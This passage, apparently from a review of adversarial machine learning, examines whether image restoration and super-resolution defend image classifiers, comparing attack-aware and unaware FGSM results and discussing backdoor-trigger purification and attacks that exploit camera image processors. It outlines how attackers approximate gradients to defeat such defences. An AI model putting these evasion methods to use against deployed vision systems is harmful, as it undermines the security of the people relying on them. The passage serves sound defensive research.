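| FGSM (one step) | 5/255 | 20.0 | 79.9 | 49.5 |
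| FGSM (one step) | 10/255 | 23.1 | 70.1 | 36.0 |
| I-FGSM (several steps) | 16/255 | 10.1 | 90.1 | 30.7 |

Against the several-step attack, the defence looks almost perfect if the attacker ignores it, but accuracy drops to 30.7% when the attacker takes it into account. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence can also succeed by randomly resizing and padding the picture while computing the perturbation. This attack reduced accuracy to 28.7%, even though it was computed for the undefended classifier.

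Mustafa and colleagues still considered the defence strong, partly because neither of two further attacks substantially broke it in their tests. One attack replaces the noise-removal step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, since the real step doesn't provide usable ones. The other averages gradients over random transformations. They report that this second attack lowered accuracy by only 8.9 points with a budget of 8/255.

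The attack that left an accuracy of about 82% at a budget of 8/255 was weak, so that figure can't be the worst case. In the paper's own table, the aware one-step attack left 49.5% at a budget of 5/255, and a budget of 8/255 permits all the same perturbations. The strongest attack at 8/255 must therefore leave 49.5% or less.

EDSR's training on natural images is also unlikely to explain the protection. Doubling the picture's size by repeating each pixel, which adds no detail, gave an accuracy of 86.4% against the unaware several-step attack, compared with 89.7% for EDSR without the noise-removal step. Shrinking the enlarged picture back to its original size lowered accuracy to 45.9%. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the classifier a picture of a different size from the one the attacker prepared for.

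This may also explain why Rajabi and colleagues found that perturbations survive super-resolution. They shrank the perturbed photograph first, so enlarging it brought the perturbation back towards its original size.

Researchers still use restoration as a defence. *ODPure* (2026) tries to remove backdoor triggers from pictures before an object detector processes them. It corrupts each picture to disrupt the trigger, then repairs it with a pre-trained diffusion restorer based on DiffBIR. An attacker who knew about this step could try to design a trigger that survives it. The developer also has to trust the downloaded restorer, the kind of component the Oak Ridge team altered.

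### Tests on real cameras and services

The closest evidence from real camera hardware concerns the image signal processor, which turns a sensor's raw readings into a colour picture. It isn't usually a restoration network, but it also processes the measurements before they reach the downstream model. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) point out in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that this processor can destroy, amplify or even create an adversarial pattern.

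They used this to attack one camera but not others with the same classifier. To compute gradients, they replaced the camera's processor with a differentiable approximation. The attack fooled the classifier in 92% of cases when it targeted a particular automotive processor, and a version that targeted particular lenses did so in 90%. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a camera's processing without its exact code, and testing one camera may miss a weakness in another.

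These are experiments rather than attacks on cameras in everyday use. Rajabi and colleagues tested Clarifai, a live commercial service, but did the enlarging themselves before submitting the faces. Dorje and colleagues simulated their attack on millimetre-wave scanners using measured signals. The Oak Ridge team mentions satellite reconnaissance as a possible target, but tested its altered networks on ordinary photographs it had digitally blurred and shrunk.
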